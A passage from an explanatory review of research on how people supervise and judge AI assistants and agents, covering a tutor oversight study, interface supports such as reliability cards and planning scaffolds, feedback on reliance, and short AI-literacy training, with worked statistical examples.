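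Some checks avoid these problems because they don't depend on another model's opinion. A program that compares the calculated deadlines with Maya's five will catch the working-day mistake however convincing the agent's explanation is, but Maya had to supply those five deadlines. Automated checking works best when a person has specified precisely what counts as a right answer, and it helps least with requirements nobody thought to write down.

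So the reply weakens the case that a person must follow every step, but someone still has to choose the checks and notice when those checks are testing the wrong thing. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether people do notice. Tom's company could then measure how often he catches errors, provided he didn't learn to recognise the planted ones.

Nobody has good figures on how much time supervision takes. In a widely quoted survey by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, 6,000 people who work mostly on computers reported saving roughly 11 hours a week with AI but losing more than half of that time to other work (*The hidden work of making AI usable*). These numbers are too weak to rely on because people had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and the lost hours include much more than supervising agents. Epoch AI used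 a better sampling method in July 2026, recruiting 1,106 employed US adults from a panel built on randomly selected addresses, but it asked about delegating tasks to AI, not about the time spent supervising it. Timed records of people's work would measure supervision time better than either survey.

### Eight tutors over three months

Most experiments on supervision last about an hour, too short to show what happens when supervising becomes a regular part of someone's job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight university tutors. They taught statistics to computer science students, 159 of whom used an AI learning assistant for their weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors had to read students' anonymised conversations with the assistant and comment on how it should have behaved.

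The students had 2,493 conversations with the assistant, and each tutor had to review at least five a week. Over twelve weeks, with no overlap, that minimum would have covered 480 conversations, or about a fifth. The tutors had time for the reviews but found them boring and tiring. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

The tutors also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, so the team used them to change the assistant only once, in week nine. A tutor who asked for shorter hints in week three would still have seen the same long ones in week eight. The tutors hadn't been told exactly how the assistant should behave, either. One noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another.

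In week nine, Faas and colleagues also added five features to the interface. Tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also liked getting feedback on their comments, but wanted it more often. The other two features, saving conversations for later and sending messages to students, drew less discussion.

After the changes, all but one of the tutors rated their sense of mastery higher, which covers understanding the task and being able to do it well. They still found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their comments mattered. All but one also rated the work as sociable as before or less so, even though they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made them more aware of how little contact they had with students.

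The study can't show that the features caused any of these changes, because it had only eight people, three weeks of the new interface and no comparison group. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so a tutor who was bored may still have been a good supervisor. It does describe conditions under which anyone would struggle to monitor their own work. The tutors couldn't learn whether their judgements were good, because they had no agreed standard to compare them with and rarely saw what happened afterwards.

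Better software could have shown them the results of their comments sooner, and where they disagreed. But as Faas and colleagues argue, somebody responsible for the course had to decide how much help the assistant should give. Tom has the same problem when a contract is ambiguous about its notice period. The agent can email the owner on the earlier date or the later one, and Tom can't learn from its log which the company would prefer.

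## Interface changes and training that aim to help users

Tom's company could train him to supervise the coding agent better, or give him an interface that directs his attention to the riskiest parts of its work. It could also change the agent so that less depends on his judgement. Tankelevitch and colleagues make the same distinction for generative AI in general. They propose features that support people's monitoring and control, as well as ways to reduce the metacognitive demand itself, mainly by making systems easier to understand and customise.

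### Supporting judgement or requiring less of it

An interface that asks Tom how each contract counts its notice days supports his monitoring, because he may realise that he doesn't know. An agent that prints the notice clause next to every deadline reduces the demand on him. He still has to read the clauses, but he doesn't need to be as good at judging which deadlines to doubt.

Reducing the metacognitive demand asks nothing extra of users, but it can take a decision away from them. ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode all emphasise guiding questions, so a student needs less self-control to avoid copying an answer. In the Turkish school experiment, a tutor with similar restrictions avoided most of the harm to exam grades. However, *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research showing that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them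 more dependent on the system. Students who want the solution can also get around the restrictions.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments with domain experts in which explanations of how an AI works gave participants a more accurate idea of their own ability, which helped them decide which tasks to delegate. But explanations also give users more text to read and judge. Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Explaining Too Much?* that chatbots increasingly show their intermediate reasoning as well.

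### The effort that support adds

A question that makes people stop and think uses some of the attention they need for the task. Suppose a tool shows Maya a 20-second question before each of the 100 prompts she writes in a week. She would spend 33 minutes on the questions. If they helped her find flaws in five prompts, and each flaw would have wasted five minutes, she would save only 25 minutes. If the tool showed a question before only the 20 riskiest prompts and she still found four of the flaws, she would spend less than seven minutes and save 20.

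To be that selective, the tool needs some information about what she is doing. *HelpCoach* (2026), which presents a tool that helps people seek AI help while solving problems, recommends tailoring support to the task and letting people's answers determine what kind of help the assistant gives. If Maya says she wants to understand a clause herself, for example, the assistant could explain the legal terms and leave the interpretation to her.

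Feedback on prompts is also hard to time. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) describes learners' reactions to ChatWise, a system that commented on their prompts before the main assistant answered. Some learners said they worked out the task and the prompt over several turns, as Maya did with her email, so one intervention at the start didn't match how they worked. Another wanted to reread the comments when writing the next prompt, but they had disappeared after a few seconds.

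People may also stop reading a question they have seen fifty times, as Tom might with approval requests. Even when the question is new, extra effort doesn't guarantee better judgement. In the experiment on AI-written plans, two questions made people think, but neither reliably outperformed a "Proceed" button.

### Reliability cards, contrasting replies, pauses and reflection

Designers have had little evidence about which kind of support to choose, because most studies test one idea at a time. Welsch (2026), in *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, collected 30 ideas from 11 experts and organised them, together with earlier research, along three dimensions:

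| Dimension | What it describes | Possible examples for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the support acts | Before she writes a prompt, while she reads the answer or after she finishes |
| Level | Whose competence she is judging | Her own grasp of contract law or the assistant's |
| Source | Who supplies the cue | Maya, by asking herself whether she could explain a clause, or the software, by showing her its error rate |

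The dimensions help separate ideas that sound alike. Telling Maya "Reflect on your work" and telling her "here is how often the assistant gets this wrong" both encourage caution, but only the second gives her information she didn't have.

Welsch then ran an experiment with 917 people and 12 problems about planning and organising. Each person used either an ordinary assistant or a version with one added support. The support was a card about the assistant's reliability on each task, contrasting replies, required pauses, or a reflection step after each problem.

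The reliability cards and contrasting replies reduced both overconfidence and the error in people's estimates of their own performance. They also made people's confidence a better guide to which answers were right across the whole set of problems, but Welsch found no clear average gain of this kind within individual problems. None of the supports clearly improved people's scores.

Confidence ratings can improve overall without getting better at separating right from wrong answers to the same problem. Suppose 100 people solve two problems, and 80 get the first right but only 40 get the second right. Without a card, everyone is 75% confident about both, so their average confidence is 15 points too high and the AUC is 0.5, which is chance. If they instead read on a card that the assistant is good at the first problem and poor at the second, and everyone reports 80% and 40%, their overconfidence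 disappears and the AUC rises to 0.71. But everyone still gives the same rating on any one problem, so the ratings don't show who got it right.

Pauses and reflection may have had less effect because they gave people no new information. Someone who has misunderstood a problem can still misunderstand it after another minute of thought, whereas two conflicting replies show that at least one of them must be wrong. This explanation came after the results, though, and testing it would take an experiment that varied the source of the cue while keeping its timing the same.

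More accurate confidence can be useful even without a clear gain in scores. Steyvers and colleagues had a similar result, because people who recognised a doubtful answer often had nothing better to replace it with. Maya, however, can ask a lawyer. Suppose she has 200 clauses to interpret, half like the first problem in the example and half like the second, and the lawyer has time to check 50. If Maya picks them at random, the lawyer will correct about 20 mistakes. If the card leads her to choose from the harder half, the lawyer will correct about 30.

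However, someone has to produce an accurate card. A researcher can measure how often an assistant is right by running it many times on 12 problems with known answers, but nobody has such figures for Maya's contracts. A card based on standard contracts could reassure her about the unusual ones, where she most needs a warning.

### Feedback on how people use the assistant

In the fraction experiment from *Designing Against Deskilling*, the researchers tried to get people to ask an AI assistant for fewer full answers before a test without AI. The assistant, built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, was still free to give full answers.

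After each practice problem, some participants saw a short three-part message that the same model generated from their chat history. "How you used the assistant" described what they had asked for. "What that meant for your practice" explained how much of the work they had done themselves, and "Something to notice" drew their attention to how well they understood the problems to come. A chart also placed the problem on a four-step scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message did not tell people how much help to ask for next.

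Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both the feedback and this reward.

| Group | Share of problems on which people asked for the full answer | People who did so at least once | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
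| No AI | – | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 39% | 62% |
| Feedback | 13% | 38% | 67% |
| Reward | 15% | 41% | 58% |
| Feedback and reward | 10% | 33% | 64% |

The researchers report the effects of feedback as odds ratios of 0.47 for requesting a full answer and 1.51 for answering a test question correctly. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The odds ratio here is the odds with feedback divided by the odds without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If someone would get a test question right 60% of the time without feedback, a ratio of 1.51 raises the odds from 1.5 to about 2.27, or a 69% chance. If they would ask for the full answer on 20% of problems without feedback, a ratio of 0.47 lowers that to about 11%.

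Across the groups with an assistant, people without feedback asked for full answers on about 16.5% of problems and people with it on 11.5%. This is a drop of roughly 30%, not the 53% that readers might infer from an odds ratio of 0.47. Average test scores rose from 60% to 65.5%, which is also less than the example above suggests. The statistical model estimates the effect for a given person, and when people differ widely in ability, the odds for the whole group change less.

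Feedback raised test scores to about the level of people who had practised without AI. This suggests that it prevented a loss but didn't make practising with the assistant more effective than practising without it. However, the loss without feedback was too small to be reliable.

The reward had no detectable effect on requests or test scores. That doesn't show that incentives fail in general, because the points weren't worth any money. The scheme also gave people who were stuck a reason to ask for the full answer, because doing so earned one point and a wrong answer earned none.

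### What did the feedback change?

Feedback didn't make people's predictions of their test scores measurably more accurate, so the experiment doesn't clearly support the obvious explanation that people chose to do more of the work because they had become better judges of their own learning. Each person made only one prediction about six questions, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. The message also dealt with how people had used the assistant, and someone can learn that they asked for four full answers without learning how they will do on a test.

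Feedback also had little effect on whether people ever asked for a full answer. Without the reward, 39% of people without feedback asked at least once, compared with 38% of those with it. Among those who asked, the average fell from about four of the nine problems that counted to about three, so feedback seems mainly to have made these people ask less often.

The drop in requests for full answers may be too small to explain the better test scores on its own. With feedback, people asked for about 0.45 fewer full answers each and got about 0.33 more test questions right. If all of the improvement came from asking less, each avoided request would have been worth roughly 0.7 of a test question. That seems like a lot, especially since everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

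The rest could have come from the "Something to notice" part of the message, which might have made people study the solutions more carefully whether or not they used the assistant. Some of it could also be luck. Giving that part to people who practise without AI would help separate these explanations. If their scores rose as much, using the assistant less couldn't be the reason.

People may also have changed their behaviour because they knew someone was tracking it. The message gave no instructions, but they could easily have guessed that the researchers preferred "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". Feedback that works through mild embarrassment could still help a student who wants to learn fractions. In an office, it might discourage Maya from asking the assistant for dates she has no reason to look up herself.

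### Planning a brief before the assistant writes it

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) tested support for an earlier part of the work in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 297 knowledge workers each write two professional briefs with AI. The scaffold, a term from education for temporary support, was a set of controls that the AI generated to fit the person's first request. The controls appeared before any draft and prompted the person to specify their goals and divide the task into parts.

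If Maya had typed "Write an email to my director about the report delay", a scaffold like this might have prompted her to say what she wanted the director to do. She could then have realized that she needed a decision without first reading four paragraphs of apology.

For the first brief, 153 people had the scaffold and 144 used the same chat and document interface without it. Those with the scaffold wrote briefs that were better organised, more clearly framed for the task and easier to act on. This result alone doesn't show that they thought better, because the scaffold's controls also gave the model more information, so someone who clicked through sensible suggestions without much thought could also have produced a better brief.

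The second brief is more informative because nobody had the scaffold. People who had used it earlier still wrote better briefs, and their prompts stated clearer goals and divided the task more effectively. They had apparently learned something about prompting. But they wrote the second brief in the same session, so they may just have remembered the kinds of questions in the scaffold. It is unknown whether they would still remember them a month later.

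About three days later, Kewenig and colleagues tested how much people remembered about the topics of their briefs. Those who had used the scaffold remembered more, though this doesn't show that they understood the topics better. Remembering what a report says is useful at work because it makes people more likely to notice when a colleague or an assistant contradicts it.

Although their work was better, people reported a higher cognitive load after the first brief and rated the AI as less helpful. By contrast, clarifying questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues made people feel better understood but also more willing to accept flawed answers.

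The experiment wasn't preregistered, which leaves more room for the researchers' choices to have affected the results. The main analysis also excluded another 45 people who entered the study, nearly all because they had no usable final text. If the scaffold had driven away people who disliked planning, the remaining group would have looked better than it should. The similar sizes of the two groups make that less likely but don't rule it out.

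In *The Metacognition Paradox*, Forshaw (2026) proposes principles for designing agents that encourage people to think about their own thinking, but expects users accustomed to fast answers to find such agents more demanding. That creates a problem for companies, because customers can switch to a less demanding assistant.

### Making the warning easier to see

A warning requires far less effort from users. ChatGPT displays a line telling users that it can make mistakes. In *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) tested a more visually prominent version of that line. In their pilot study, people took longer to respond and took more actions to regulate their own work. The researchers interpret this as a sign of better monitoring and control.

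Taking longer is weak evidence of better judgement. People might have spent the extra time checking the answer, reading the warning, or hesitating over a correct answer. To tell whether judgement improved, a study would have to record whether people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

A general warning also gives Maya no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If it lowers her confidence in every answer by ten points, it may correct her overconfidence, but she will still trust the same answers most and least. It doesn't give her a way to check the answers either, which Mitchell and colleagues found lacking in agents. A link from the 60-day figure to the clause it came from would help Maya more than larger type.

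### Four minutes of reading

Training could help people with every assistant, whatever its interface. The LSAT studies by Fernandes and colleagues linked higher self-rated understanding of AI with slightly more overestimation, but they didn't test the effect of training.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short AI literacy text with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 to read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

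They then solved eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of the correct ones, compared with 19%, and this difference was statistically reliable. On average, the full-text group made about 3.4 mistakes across the eight puzzles and the other group made 3.0. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

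So the text may have made students more suspicious in general without helping them tell which answers to doubt. Consistent with this, students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones.

The paper's title is too confident for such a small experiment. Given the averages and their spread, the true effect on accepting wrong advice could plausibly be anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. Puppart and Aru also cite contrary findings, including that a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. They cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) as evidence that reminders to verify AI output can do the same. In that experiment, 400 people attempted logic problems and image-based estimates on their own before they saw a language model's advice.

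The task probably made rejecting a recommendation riskier than usual. Once students rejected one, its answer disappeared from the multiple-choice options. This stopped them from rejecting everything just to try the puzzles themselves, but someone who rejected a correct answer, worked through the puzzle and came to agree with ChatGPT could no longer choose that answer.

### A two-hour workshop

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why they can be wrong, and discussed common problems in AI answers. Then, in small groups, they practised with a given goal and prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

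Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who hadn't attended it solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, but the pupils didn't know this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
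| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt that lacked information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for complete prompts could be due to chance, but the others were statistically reliable. Pupils from the workshop also distinguished more clearly between answers to complete and incomplete prompts when they judged whether the chatbot was right.

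General suspicion could explain part of this pattern. The workshop pupils accepted fewer prompts overall, and although they scored higher on a direct measure of telling the two kinds of prompt apart, the difference was not reliable. The main analysis of follow-up questions covered only incomplete prompts, where another question was likely to help. The best evidence that the pupils had become more discerning is that they judged the chatbot's answers better.

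Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it. This might matter because noticing that a prompt might be faulty doesn't help much if the replacement is worse. When pupils without the workshop rejected a complete prompt, their answers scored about four points lower out of 20 than when they accepted one, presumably because their own prompts often left something out. Pupils who had attended the workshop showed no such loss.

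The design leaves room for other explanations. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random, and had no measure of pupils' science ability. A class with a better science teacher might have scored higher without any workshop. The analysis treated pupils as independent of their classes, so it probably understates the uncertainty. About a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, and those who took it may not have been typical.

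### Why the two training studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every way that could matter:

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About four minutes | Two hours |
| Activity | Reading | Explanation, discussion and practice |
| Time until the test | None | Two days |
| Use of AI in the test | Screenshots of finished answers | A working chatbot |
| Main behaviour measured | Accepting or rejecting right and wrong answers | Choosing prompts, judging answers and asking follow-up questions |

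The French pupils may have done better because they had practised deciding what to do about a bad answer. The Estonian students read a text that told them ChatGPT could be wrong, which many of them may have known already. They felt better informed than the other group in their study about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not reliably better informed about its limitations.

But the difference in measures may explain the difference in results as much as the training does. A student who came away doubting everything ChatGPT produces would reject more incomplete prompts and ask more follow-up questions, which would count as an improvement in the French study, but would also reject more correct answers, which would count as a failure in the Estonian one. The French pupils could also resolve their doubts by asking the chatbot another question, while the Estonian students had to accept or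 reject what they saw.

A direct comparison would randomly assign students to the text, the workshop or neither, and give them all the same test with a working chatbot. The test would need many correct answers and complete prompts, because unnecessary suspicion shows up only when nothing is wrong.

### Confidence, behaviour, scores and learning

An intervention can count as working if it changes people's confidence, their behaviour, the quality of their work with AI or what they can do without it. The interventions studied differed in which of these they changed.

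| Study | What changed | What didn't reliably change |
|---|---|---|
| Welsch (cards and contrasting replies) | Confidence | Task score |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* (feedback) | Requests for full answers, test score without AI | Accuracy of predicted test scores |
| Kewenig and colleagues | Prompting, quality of the briefs, recall of the topic | – |
| Schneider and Kharlamova | Response time, actions to regulate work | – |
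| Puppart and Aru | Rejection of correct advice, which increased | Acceptance of wrong advice, confidence |
| Clerc and colleagues | Follow-up questions, acceptance of incomplete prompts, task score | Measured ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones |

Two of the largest experiments don't show the whole sequence that the usual theory predicts, in which better monitoring leads to better control and then to better results. Reliability cards improved people's confidence but did not clearly improve their scores. Feedback on fraction practice improved behaviour and test scores without a measurable improvement in self-assessment.

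The theory could still be correct despite both results. People with reliability cards may have had no useful way to act on their doubts, and a single prediction about a six-question test may have been too crude to detect better monitoring. But some support may also work by changing a habit directly. If so, a designer who wants Maya to learn contract law could prompt her to attempt each clause before she sees the summary, whether or not she becomes a better judge of her own ability.

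The French pupils had a chatbot throughout their test, so their extra point out of 20 shows that they used it somewhat better, not that they had learned more science. Only the fraction experiment tested a skill without AI, and it did so minutes after practice. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly evaluated strategies for encouraging reflection within single sessions.

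Asking people whether the support helped them cannot replace these measures. Among the French pupils, final scores had almost no correlation with views of AI (0.01) or answers to a metacognition questionnaire (0.04). The knowledge workers who used the scaffold wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful, so a company that chose features by customer ratings would probably have removed the scaffold.
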